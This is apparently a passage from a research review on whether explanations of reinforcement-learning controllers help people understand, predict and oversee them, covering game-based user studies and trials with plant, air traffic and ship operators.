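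It may be better to predict the outcome itself. Saulières describes a method that records how often an agent has reached its goal from each state and reports this as a probability of success. For the steam valve, the display could show the chance that the level will stay within its band for the next ten minutes if the controller continues, and the chance if the operator takes over. The second figure would be harder to estimate, because it depends on what the operator does and how recently they have practised.

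## Which explanations help people understand and predict a controller?

A faithful explanation may still not help people understand a controller. Only experiments with people can show whether maps, bars or forecasts do, and such experiments are fairly rare. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study.

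In most existing experiments, students or people recruited online watched an agent play a simple game. Some researchers then asked participants how the agent worked or what it would do next, while others asked what goal it was pursuing or why it had failed. Many also asked how satisfied or confident participants felt. An explanation can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Describing how the agent works

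Anderson and colleagues tested their reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. One group saw only the game, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw reward bars, and one saw all three. The saliency maps were attributions: the software changed a property of an object, for example by turning an enemy into a friend, and measured how much each predicted reward changed. The tutorial described the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which is easy to grasp but wrongly suggests that the agent has a gaze.

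After watching 14 decisions, each participant described the agent's method in writing. The researchers marked each description against four basic facts worth 25 per cent each, with small adjustments for subtle points and errors. Participants who had both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than those who had neither (p = 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one in 200 experiments). Those who saw reward bars, with or without maps, also scored higher as a group than those who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.086).

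Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both explanations, the reward bars and the maps, to improve significantly on the control group. This holds when the four groups are taken separately, but they report no test comparing the combination with reward bars alone, so the maps may have added little.

People seemed to learn different things from the reward bars and the saliency maps. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was maximizing its score, 36 had seen reward bars. All eight who noticed its "paranoia" about harming friendly units had also seen the bars, although most people with the bars missed it. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die, since ten of the 15 who mentioned this had seen them.

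### Predicting the next move

Before each decision, the same participants predicted which object the agent would attack. They saw the explanation only after answering, so their predictions depended on what they had learned from earlier decisions. No display led to the best predictions at all 14 decisions. At four of them, at least three-quarters of the people without any explanation predicted correctly, which left little room for improvement. At three others, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best.

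Anderson and colleagues attribute this to overload. At one decision, a participant without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy in the poorest health. Some participants with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen and reached the wrong answer. Those with both also took longer at every decision than the sum of the extra times for each explanation would predict. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined, even though they had at least eight minutes per decision.

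*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps with ordinary screenshots. To make the maps, software removed one object at a time from a Ms. Pac-Man screen and shaded the object according to how much the agent's predicted reward changed. Forty people watched short clips that stopped just before an important move. Half then saw three saliency maps of the final moments, and the other half saw three screenshots. The two groups predicted the next move about equally well, at 58.0 per cent with maps and 56.5 per cent with screenshots. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

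The averages hide large differences between clips. In one, 75 per cent of the screenshot group expected the agent to go left for a cherry, as a human player might. The agent instead went down towards some pellets, which 60 per cent of the saliency group predicted because the pellets were dark on the map. Maps also helped in a second clip, but screenshots were better in a third. The maps left out the walls and did not clearly identify the objects, so the saliency group lacked information the others had. In a control room, a map would normally appear beside the ordinary display, an arrangement which this experiment did not test.

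*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which a one-sentence explanation worked better than a map. In the experiment, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square, passing coloured shapes on the way. Some shapes were dangerous, but nobody told the participants which. The researchers chose the dangerous colour after each person's first prediction, so that everyone's first prediction was wrong. Participants then saw the correct answer, in most cases with one of three explanations, and made two more predictions.

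| Explanation after each round | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Sentence naming the danger on the other path | 86% |
| Average predicted reward for each path | 67% |
| Heatmap of predicted reward across the grid | 63% |
| None, only the correct answer | 55% |

Only the difference between the sentence and no explanation was statistically significant. The sentence also had an advantage because the task depended on knowing which colour was dangerous, and a typical sentence said that the other path passed "dangerous blue obstacles". People who saw the heatmap or the averages had to work out the colour themselves. The experiment shows that people can use a relevant fact stated in words, but it doesn't establish that sentences are generally better than pictures.

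Explanations that are easy to understand can also be wrong. The software composed these sentences from separate networks trained alongside the agent, one for each source of reward. Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined the networks' outputs to choose actions, which matched the agent's 72 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent in states where at least one source had a strong influence. The participants saw only three episodes, so their success gives little evidence of how often the explanations would mislead someone over a whole shift.

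Diagrams of cause and effect may help with more complicated behaviour. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) tested this in *CausalXRL* with eight people who had long experience of strategy games. Each made predictions about a game several steps ahead under two conditions. In one, they saw a diagram with arrows showing how the number of one type of unit affected another. In the other, they saw SHAP values and could look back at earlier states. All eight answers were correct with the diagram, compared with four of eight without it. If each person gave one answer per condition, four people did better with the diagram and none did worse, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if the diagram made no difference. Zhang and colleagues rightly call the study exploratory. One participant needed help to understand why two types of unit each reduced the number of the other, which looked like a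 contradiction but was a trade-off in production.

Predictions can cover more than the next move. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a study in which people answered questions about when a team of search-and-rescue agents would do a task, why it would not, and what could happen next. Their answers improved, which the paper attributes to explanations that included uncertain conditions as well as certain ones.

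### Naming the goal

A person can often guess an agent's next move without knowing what it is trying to achieve. Towers and colleagues therefore trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and then ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people recruited online a moment from the game with an explanation and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation. Random guesses would be right 25 per cent of the time.

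| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent at a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% |

People shown saliency maps identified the agent's goal no better than chance. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, the most common answer was that it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map can only work here if the network relies on the same features for a goal that people consider important for it. Otherwise people see a highlighted object, recall why a human player would care about it, and choose the wrong goal.

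The reward forecast helped mainly with one goal, losing a life. About half of the answers for that agent were correct, because it was the only one that forecast negative rewards. Answers for the other three goals were close to chance. The result is still encouraging for supervision, since a supervisor would want to catch an agent that seeks harm.

The video probably did best because viewers could see the agent chasing ghosts. It also showed a stretch of behaviour, while the sentence and the saliency map covered a single action. Operators at Yokkaichi apparently also became comfortable with their controller by watching it work. But the method needs a similar moment in the training record. When a condition is new to the controller, the closest recording may show it behaving sensibly in a different situation.

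### Finding the cause of a failure

The experiment by Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, comes closest of these to diagnosis. They trained agents to make coffee in a game world, using ingredients such as lava so that participants could not rely on common sense. To make each agent fail, they trained it on one fixed layout, then removed, moved or blocked an object.

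Seventy people watched videos of four failures, with four snapshots from each, and tried to identify the object and what had happened to it, out of 16 possible combinations. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a picture of how the surroundings would have had to look for the agent to act correctly. These pictures came from a network that had learned to predict the game backwards, from each state to the one before.

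| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The improvement was large and statistically significant for every type of failure. Both groups took a little over three and a half minutes per failure, so the extra pictures did not slow people down.

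The agent had come to depend on an object the task did not require, much as a process controller might depend on an irrelevant sensor. Even with the pictures, nearly three-quarters of the participants did not notice this dependence.

The other group had no explanation, so another type of explanation might have worked as well as the pictures. The participants also knew that the agent had failed and that someone had tampered with its surroundings, and the researchers had included a snapshot of the moment it went wrong. An operator would have to notice the failure and find that moment before any such comparison could help.

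### Satisfaction, confidence and trust

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than testing whether it did, but their answers can be misleading. In Towers and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their understanding of the next-action sentence at 3.50 out of 5, almost the same as the video's 3.56, although they identified the goal far less often with the sentence than with the video. They gave the reward forecast the lowest rating, 3.01, even though it produced the second-best results. After reading the next-action sentence, people gave 48 answers with the highest level of confidence, and only 21 per cent of those were right. Towers and colleagues note that two earlier studies with different tasks also found weak links between how people rated explanations and how well they performed.

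Ratings and performance did agree in Alabdulkarim and colleagues' grid experiment. Among people who called their explanation useful, 89 per cent had made both predictions correctly. They had seen the right answer after each prediction, so they had some basis for judging the explanation. Operators often lack such feedback. If an operator lets a controller close a valve and nothing bad happens, the explanation could still have been wrong, because closing the valve may have been harmless anyway.

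Reported trust is even harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues found that people who saw the generated pictures reported more trust, although the agent had failed in all four scenarios. Some may have been rating the failure report rather than the agent, since at least one question asked about "the tool". If they did trust the agent more, the explanation raised their trust when it should have lowered it.

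The largest experiment, reported in *The value of real-time automated explanations in stochastic planning* (Goldman, Bustin and colleagues, 2025), tested 800 people online in simulated automated driving. The car used a planner, software that works out manoeuvres under uncertainty. Some participants received notifications about the planner's reasoning during the drive, while others had only a display that changed with the situation. Those who received notifications reported significantly less misunderstanding.

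Understanding improved only among people who had used driver-assistance features and people who had not but did not start out distrusting them. Trust increased only in narrower groups, including people over 60 who had used such features and did not distrust them. With 800 participants, the study would probably have detected a large effect on trust across the whole sample. Effects in subgroups are weaker evidence than effects across the whole sample, because researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will usually find a few by chance. But it is plausible that people with some experience of automation get more from a short message, since they already know roughly what the car is trying to do.

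### Why the measures disagree

An explanation can succeed by one measure and fail by another. Suppose the distillation column's display reports that the controller is closing the steam valve because the liquid level is low. The operator may find this clear and satisfying, trust the controller more, and correctly predict that it will keep closing the valve. But if the level sensor is reading low while the real level is normal, the operator could still miss the fault.

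The results below come from different tasks, so percentages can be compared directly only within a row.

| Explanation | Measure | Result | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Describing the agent | Higher score, not significant | No maps | Anderson and colleagues |
| Saliency maps | Next move | 58.0% | 56.5% with screenshots | Iyer and colleagues |
| Saliency map | Agent's goal | 22.5% | 25% by guessing | Towers and colleagues |
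| Reward bars | Describing the agent | Significantly higher score | No bars | Anderson and colleagues |
| Saliency maps and reward bars | Describing the agent | Significantly higher score | Neither | Anderson and colleagues |
| Forecast of rewards | Agent's goal | 34.9% | 25% by guessing | Towers and colleagues |
| Video of similar behaviour | Agent's goal | 53.0% | 25% by guessing | Towers and colleagues |
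| Sentence naming a danger | Two later moves | 86% | 55% with no explanation | Alabdulkarim and colleagues |
| Cause-and-effect diagram | Events several steps ahead | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 with SHAP and earlier states | Zhang and colleagues |
| Picture of expected surroundings | Cause of a failure | 65% | 27% with no explanation | Singh and colleagues |
| Real-time notifications | Self-rated misunderstanding | Significantly lower | Changing display only | Goldman and colleagues |

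How well operators recognise faults is the measure most relevant to supervision, because they must recognise a fault before they can choose the right response. Predicting the next action is also useful, since an operator who knows what the controller normally does can notice when it does something else. But prediction alone does not show that someone can judge an action. For example, a person who has learned that an agent always attacks the weakest enemy can predict its next target without knowing whether attacking that target is a good idea.

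A better test would mix correct and incorrect controller actions and ask people to accept or reject each one. Researchers could count the incorrect actions people accepted and the correct ones they rejected. An explanation that made people accept everything would score well on a trust questionnaire but poorly on this test. Satisfaction cannot replace a measure of performance, but it still matters because operators may ignore a display they dislike.

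### The missing test of attention weights

None of these experiments tested a controller's own attention weights as a separate condition, and no other study with non-experts seems to have done so. The saliency maps were all attributions, so their mixed results do not show how people would perform with attention weights.

*What and When to Explain?*, an on-road study of automated vehicles, includes visual explanations called "attention" and "perception", and a combination of the two. The label "attention" alone does not establish that the display showed weights from inside the driving system. The study concerns passengers, who do not have to supervise the driving.

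A fair experiment would give every group the same ordinary display and the same controller. One group would also see the controller's attention weights, another an attribution map, and a third a map with the same colours in random places. The random map matters because any highlighting might make people look more carefully or feel better informed. If people detected faults equally well with the real and random maps, the information in the weights would not have helped them.

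### From games to control rooms

Trained operators may respond differently because they already know the process. A beginner gets most of what they need from being told that blue obstacles are dangerous, but an experienced operator already knows that high pressure is. But an operator might get more from a saliency map than a student does, because they can recognise when a controller is responding to an irrelevant measurement. Expertise can also mislead people, as it did those who reasonably expected Ms. Pac-Man to go for the cherry when the agent had learned something else.

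The games also made the task easier than it would be in a plant. They had few possible actions, and participants could usually see all the relevant objects. In a plant, a valve can move to any position, its effect may take an hour to appear, and the operator sees the process only through sensors that can fail. The researchers stopped the game at important moments, whereas a plant keeps running and operators must work out for themselves which moments matter. Participants also had no alarms to answer and nothing to lose if they were wrong.

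Failures were also far more common than they would be in real use. Singh and colleagues' agents failed every time, so participants were always looking for a cause. A good plant controller may work for months without a serious error, and if Bainbridge is right about monitoring, operators will then stop checking it closely. An explanation that helps an alert person find a known failure may not help someone who has no reason to suspect one.

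Practice could improve or worsen these results. Iyer and colleagues also asked people whether saliency maps matched a clip they had just watched. Accuracy rose from 56.5 per cent in the first ten trials to 65.5 per cent in the last ten, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that people's predictions improved over 14 decisions. Operators would use a display for months, and in that time they might learn to read a difficult one or stop reading it.

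## What happened when trained operators were given explanations?

In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) tested a prototype dashboard with eight control-room operators at a copper mine and six at a paper mill. It showed them a neural network's own attention scores, which the game experiments had left out. The model only makes forecasts. At the mine it predicted the copper concentration in flotation, which separates copper minerals from waste rock. At the mill it predicted kappa, a measure of how well the wood has turned into pulp. The operators therefore had no controller to overrule, but they still had to work out which measurements the network was responding to and whether that made sense.

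### Forecasts at a mine and a mill

The model was a temporal fusion transformer, a network that weights its input variables and computes attention over past moments. The dashboard had four views: the forecast, a chart of how precise past forecasts had been, a matrix of importance scores for the sensors, and the readings of individual sensors with the attention score for each time step. Zhang and colleagues describe feature importance as a technique applied from outside a finished model, but they also write that the transformer produces its own variable weights. If the matrix showed those weights, it was closer to an attention display than to an attribution.

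Most operators did not understand the matrix at first glance, but it led them to look at the high-scoring sensors first, which is useful on a process with many instruments. Those who knew less about AI often took a high score to mean that the sensor's variable would cause the forecast to change. For example, the flow of a chemical reagent might score highly in the copper forecast. The reagent may affect the copper concentration, or both may depend on the type of ore arriving that day. An operator who assumes the reagent is the cause may adjust it for no benefit.

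Kappa changes slowly, so its recent values are a sensible basis for forecasting it, and the display at the mill showed them as an important input. Operators who read importance as cause found this absurd, because they took it to mean that kappa caused itself. Other operators understood the matrix but disagreed with which inputs the model treated as important. Attention scores for single time steps did not help much either, as operators still found it hard to see why a sensor had received its score.

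The model only made predictions, but most participants at both sites also thought it adjusted the important variables by itself to improve the results, and a few thought it could act directly on the process. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the operators assumed it worked like the automatic control functions they already used, some of which calculate and apply a dose without human help. An operator who believes a forecasting tool also controls the plant may wait for it to fix a problem it can only predict.

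The operators mostly wanted to examine the process in their usual way. When a key measurement drifts, they plot several variables on one chart and look for a pattern they recognize from experience as a cause. The dashboard could not show all the sensors at once, so they had to find one sensor, remember its value at a particular time, then scroll to another to compare. One operator said that being able to compare variables, and to learn and teach with the tool, would increase trust in it. Participants also wanted an easy way to give feedback and to be told how it affected the model. A few said they would trust the model less if its forecasts were wrong.

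Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that feature importance alone was not enough. They recommend stating clearly what the model can do, showing its confidence or accuracy, giving an overview with details on request, and considering other explanations, such as causal effects. Showing accuracy will take some care, because operators sometimes misread the bands on the precision chart as limits that copper recovery or kappa should stay within. Even after the researchers corrected them, the operators generally did not use the chart to judge the forecast.

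Zhang and colleagues also make a riskier suggestion, that the matrix should mainly show sensors that operators consider important. They argue that this would give operators a better basis for judging the model, and that it could build trust even where those sensors do not match the variables the model uses. The display would then be more plausible to operators but less faithful to the model. For example, the mine's model used the day of the month as an input, and operators could not see why. The researchers suggest that such variables may be inappropriate for people with little experience of machine learning. But if a copper forecast depends heavily on the date, operators have good reason to be suspicious of it, and leaving the date out of the display would hide that reason from them.

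The evidence comes from interviews, and the study reports "most" or "a few" participants rather than exact counts. For safety reasons, the operators used a separate system in a separate room. They saw all the explanations together, so the study cannot show which ones helped. It documents well how operators misread importance scores, but it doesn't measure whether any explanation led to better decisions.

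### A heatmap for air traffic controllers

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) compared a display that included an explanation with one that didn't. They recruited 11 experts and 10 students at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The experts had an average of 15 years' operational experience. Seven were instructors, and the others were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The students were in the last stage of their course, just before their first posting.

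The software used a genetic algorithm, not a neural network, to propose ways to keep aircraft apart. A genetic algorithm starts with many candidate solutions, here sets of flight paths, and scores each one. It keeps mostly the best, alters and recombines them, and repeats the process. The scores depended on how long any conflict lasted, how long the paths were, and how many changes of direction the controller would have to order.

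Participants saw the result in two forms. The plain display, which Cartocci and colleagues call BlackBox, showed the proposed paths, the orders to give in sequence, and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heatmap added the paths the algorithm had tried. It was green where an aircraft would stay more than seven nautical miles from the others and red where it would come closer.

Cartocci and colleagues compare this map with the heatmaps that methods such as SHAP produce, but a SHAP heatmap colours the inputs to a decision, whereas this one colours the possible outcomes. A controller can use it to check whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right, or keep its new heading for longer, so it works more like a contrastive explanation. It shows why a path is safe, but not why the algorithm preferred it to another safe path, because the colours do not reflect path length or the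 number of orders. Experienced controllers said in interviews that they spread delays and detours across several flights, and they felt that the algorithm did not fully capture this.

Each participant used each display in a warm-up scenario and then in one scenario that counted. An electrode headset recorded brain activity, from which the researchers calculated a workload index:

workload = theta activity at the front of the head / alpha activity towards the back

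Theta and alpha are slow rhythms in the brain's electrical activity. Theta tends to rise with mental effort and alpha tends to fall, so a higher ratio of theta to alpha suggests harder work. The researchers used the difference in alpha activity between the right and left sides of the forehead as a sign of whether a person is drawn towards something or wants to avoid it. Participants also filled in questionnaires.

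| Outcome | Effect of the heatmap | p |
|---|---|---|
| Workload index | Lower | 0.034 |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher | 0.048 |
| Acceptance index from brain activity | No significant difference | 0.070 |
| Perceived effect on work performance | No significant difference | 0.620 |

The two positive results are weak. Neither would pass the simplest correction for multiple tests, which for four outcomes requires p to be below 0.0125. Participants also rated their trust, their situation awareness and how comprehensible each solution was, but the published results cover only willingness and work performance. Of the unreported ratings, comprehensibility is the most directly relevant to explanations.

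The size of the workload effect also needs some care. Cartocci and colleagues give it as 0.016 and label it partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation an effect accounts for after other known sources of variation have been set aside. Their own table gives a different answer. The variation due to the heatmap is 0.313 and the unexplained variation within people is 1.139, so

partial eta squared = 0.313 / (0.313 + 1.139) ≈ 0.22

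The published 0.016 is the heatmap's share of all the variation in the study, and more than 90 per cent of that variation came from differences between people. The heatmap's effect was therefore fairly substantial compared with how much each person's index varied between displays, but very small compared with how much people differed from each other. We can't tell from either figure whether the change would matter at work. A lower index could mean that controllers understood the solution more easily, or that they checked it less.

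In the interviews, the experts ultimately favoured the plain display, which they found simple and familiar. They thought the heatmap could clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants also worried that it might hold a controller's attention on one spot. The students generally preferred the heatmap, although they were interested in both. This split did not show clearly in the questionnaires. Students were more willing than experts to use the tool in either form (p = 0.002), but the heatmap's effect on willingness did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.427). With 11 people in one group and 10 in the other, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

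Participants thought the heatmap was more useful for training and planning than for live traffic, and they wanted to be able to call up the tools when a situation was busy or complex. This fits Fennedy and colleagues' finding that licensed controllers saw less need for an explanation when the AI's advice matched their own assessment. Cartocci and colleagues did not record how quickly or accurately participants resolved conflicts, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell from the study whether the heatmap improved performance.

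### What navigators understood

Research on ships has come closer to measuring how explanations affect a supervisor's understanding. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 34 navigators interpreted information from a system that steers a ship away from collisions and shallow water. The researchers created 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, its planned actions, its reasoning and the data it had used.

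Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic reduced awareness, increased workload and slowed comprehension at every level of transparency, except that transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on the comprehension level of situation awareness. Navigators understood the system's reasoning well even in heavy traffic, when supervisors most need to understand it.

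When the display included the system's reasoning, navigators took longer to understand what it had decided and what it planned to do. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise caution in time-critical work.

Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance, but none on workload. The effects on task performance include a drawback, the longer comprehension time. To design the display, Van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know when avoiding a collision, and worked on the interface with five. This preparation may explain part of the benefit, because the navigators received information chosen to fit their task, whereas the mine and mill operators received whatever weights their model produced.

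The University of South-Eastern Norway states in its announcement of the thesis defence, *Public defense* (2024), that transparency makes it easier for operators to decide whether to intervene. That is a reasonable inference from better awareness, but it goes further than the experiment, in which the navigators had to interpret the system, not take over from it.

A later ship-simulator study had less consistent results. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) built several layers of labels, diagrams and simulations that explained what a collision-avoidance system was doing. Nautical students and licensed navigators used them and answered questions that tested their awareness of the current situation. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next. But the layers did not improve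 awareness uniformly across its three levels, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

A good forecast could plausibly make navigators passive, because someone who can watch a simulation of the ship passing safely has less reason to work out a manoeuvre independently. The preference for projection also supports lookahead explanations, though only as evidence of what people prefer. Van de Merwe co-authored this study too, so the disagreement is not between opposing groups of researchers, and differences in the displays or tasks may explain it. *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* describes another simulator study, in which navigators saw a suggested route on their electronic chart and then gave their views on how trustworthy and interpretable the system was. Those views can help designers, but they don't establish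 whether transparency improves awareness.

### Transparency in other industries

Before the ship experiment, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 studies of transparency in safety-critical work. It concluded that transparency had a promising effect on performance, without added workload, when people respond to a system's proposals or supervise it. The ship experiment's workload results match the review, but its performance results are harder to match because the navigators became better informed but slower.

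In a talk about this work, van de Merwe (2023) drew on Endsley to list some conditions under which transparency fails. The information can get lost among everything else on the screen, designers may not integrate it with the rest of the display, and it has little effect if the operator has no means of control. The air traffic experts' complaint about clutter is an example of the first problem, and the scrolling at the mine and the mill is one of the second, because operators had to connect the importance scores to the sensor readings themselves.

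Experiments in nuclear power plant simulators suggest another limit. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* covers three experiments with licensed crews. In two, making the automation of individual components more transparent improved performance. In the third, the automation took over the plant and carried out whole procedures while dedicated displays showed what it was doing, and the experiment found no such benefit.

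An AI controller may resemble either kind of automation. One that adjusts a single steam valve is close to component-level automation, and an operator can check its action against one or two readings. A controller that starts up an entire unit carries out a sequence in which each action depends on earlier ones and prepares for later ones, so there is much more to explain. The nuclear result is a good reason not to assume that an explanation that helps with a valve will also help with a whole procedure, though it doesn't rule out that transparency could help there, since another display might have worked.

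### Advice in a simulated chemical plant

The nearest thing to a learned controller in these experiments is an advisory system for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which had 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, plus a few university staff. They knew the basic chemistry and had an hour of training, but they were not plant operators. They then spent another hour handling three faults, including the failure of the controller that maintains pressure in the methanol tank.

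There were four set-ups. The first had paper procedures and an unsorted list of alarms. The second also had paper procedures, but its alarms were sorted by priority. The third had sorted alarms and procedures on the screen, and the fourth added a box with suggestions from an AI.

The suggestions came from two models. The first was an influence diagram, a network of causes, probabilities and preferences that experts had built from their knowledge of the plant. It detected the fault and selected the steps to take. If a step required an exact setting, the second model, a reinforcement-learning policy, supplied the number. The screen showed this number only if it fell within a range that the influence diagram supported. Otherwise it showed just the range. This protects the operator from a strange setting, but it also hides the disagreement between the models, which might be a useful warning.

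Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 people who had on-screen procedures with or without the suggestion box, apparently two of the four groups. (They give the group sizes as 23 and 25, which add up to 48.)

| Measure | People with AI suggestions, compared with those without |
|---|---|
| Time to react, respond and recover | Shorter |
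| Agreement with the settings in the manual | Closer |
| Number of alarms | Fewer |
| Plant screens opened | Fewer |
| Recovery of the plant and consequences | About the same |
| Reported workload | Lower |
| Situation awareness | Lower |
| "Overall performance" | Lower |

People with the suggestions were quicker and followed the manual more closely, but overall performance was about the same in both groups. Abbas and colleagues base these comparisons on a chart of averages and report no significance tests. The last row is also hard to interpret because they define overall performance by recovery time in one place and by how correctly the plant was stabilised in another. Recovery was faster with the AI, so its users should have performed better overall under the first definition.

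The lower awareness is the most worrying result, though Abbas and colleagues list increased awareness as a benefit in their abstract. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) are more cautious in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*. They report better performance and lower workload, but warn that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the system's guidance. The eye-tracking data fit this warning, since people with the suggestion box looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures during critical alarms.

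Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured awareness. One method was to ask participants questions while they worked, and Amazu and colleagues explain that many participants answered these at around the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes. People with the AI got their first question as early as the second minute, because the suggestions arrived early, and some of their questions were about the suggestions instead of the alarms. The two groups were therefore not tested in quite the same way. But awareness was also lower on a questionnaire that everyone filled in after each scenario, so the questions asked during the task probably do not explain the whole result.

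None of this isolates the effect of an explanation. The suggestion box gave the probable cause of the fault, the steps to take and sometimes an exact setting, and it often appeared before the alarm. The slower responses of people without the box could be due to the lack of advice, early warning or a stated cause. To test the explanation, the researchers would have needed another group that received the same advice equally early but wasn't told the cause.

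The only direct evidence about explanation is a correlation. People who rated the AI's suggestions as more explainable also scored higher on the awareness questions. Abbas and colleagues write that greater understanding of the AI "yields" greater awareness, but the causation could run the other way, because someone who already understands why the tank is losing pressure will find advice about the nitrogen valve easier to follow. Abbas and colleagues also looked at dozens of measures and kept correlations stronger than 0.4. In a group of 25, two unrelated measures would correlate that strongly by chance, positively or negatively, about one time in 20.

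Many participants in the larger experiment ignored the AI and used the on-screen procedures. Some turned to it only when they realised they did not have time for the whole procedure. Others tried to follow both, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and stopped using the AI. Amazu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since both sources covered the same task in different forms. An explanation that linked each suggestion to a step in the procedure might have prevented the confusion, although nobody tested one.

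### Samples, realism and mistakes

The studies differ in what they compared as much as in who took part.

| Study | Participants | System | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 control-room operators | Transformer that forecasts a process | None, all explanations shown together |
| Cartocci and colleagues | 11 expert and 10 student air traffic controllers | Genetic algorithm that proposes flight paths | Heatmap or plain solution |
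| van de Merwe and colleagues | 34 navigators | Ship collision avoidance | Four levels of transparency |
| Madsen and colleagues | Nautical students and licensed navigators | Ship collision avoidance | Transparency layers |
| *Human Performance Benefits* | Licensed nuclear crews | Component and procedure automation | Transparency of the automation |
| Abbas and colleagues | 47 people, apparently mostly students | Influence diagram and reinforcement learning | AI suggestions or none |

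The ship experiment by van de Merwe and colleagues gives the best evidence that an explanation improves understanding, because it varied the amount of explanation directly and had more trained participants than any other study that reported its sample size. However, it covered only one system and one kind of task. The study of attention scores used real operators and data from their own plants, but had no comparison condition. The only study with a reinforcement-learning policy had the busiest task, with alarms sounding and a plant that could overheat, but its participants were not operators. Only the nuclear experiments combined trained crews with control of a whole plant, and in those experiments the benefit of transparency disappeared once automation ran the procedures.

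None of the comparisons in the table is between correct and incorrect advice. At the formaldehyde plant, Abbas and colleagues treated the learned policy's settings as ideal and measured performance by each person's distance from them. A participant who copied every number without thinking would therefore receive a perfect score. They found that people who strayed further from the suggestions had slower recoveries and lower awareness. This would be expected if the suggestions were good, and it does not show whether the participants could have recognised a bad one.

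The air traffic study came closer to the problem by accident. In interviews, Cartocci and colleagues heard that some controllers, especially students, doubted their own solution when the algorithm proposed a different one. There is often more than one safe way to separate two aircraft, so either solution, or both, may have been right. Without a record of errors, it is impossible to tell whether the doubts were justified.

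## Do explanations help operators intervene in time?

An intervention is timely if it takes effect while correction can still prevent the harm. Suppose an AI controller is letting the temperature in a reactor rise by 4 degrees a minute, and the temperature is 20 degrees below its trip limit, where the safety system shuts the reactor down. The limit is five minutes away. Extra cooling takes 90 seconds to act, and the operator needs 30 seconds to command it, which leaves

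300 − 90 − 30 = 180 seconds

for noticing the rise and judging whether to overrule the controller.

An explanation that takes 40 seconds to read uses up more than a fifth of this time. It is worth reading only if it saves more than 40 seconds elsewhere, for example by pointing straight to a faulty flow meter, or if it prevents a wrong decision. An operator has time to read it if they notice the rise after 60 seconds, but not if they notice it after 150.

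Noticing a problem sooner can therefore help an operator more than understanding it faster. A warning at 30 degrees below the limit instead of 20 would give the operator another 150 seconds, nearly as much as the whole time for noticing and judging.

### Measuring detection and judgement

An explanation could help an operator detect a controller's error earlier, or it could help them judge whether to overrule an action they have already noticed. Most experiments test only the judgement. A system makes a recommendation, the participant accepts or rejects it, and nobody has to notice anything unprompted. Three measures separate the two effects:

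- Response time runs from the start of the controller's error to the operator's command. Many experimenters start the clock when a recommendation appears, which leaves out the time needed to notice a problem.
- Missed errors are wrong actions or recommendations that the operator accepts.
- Needless overrides are correct actions or recommendations that the operator rejects.

A standard way to combine missed errors and needless overrides comes from signal detection theory:

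d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

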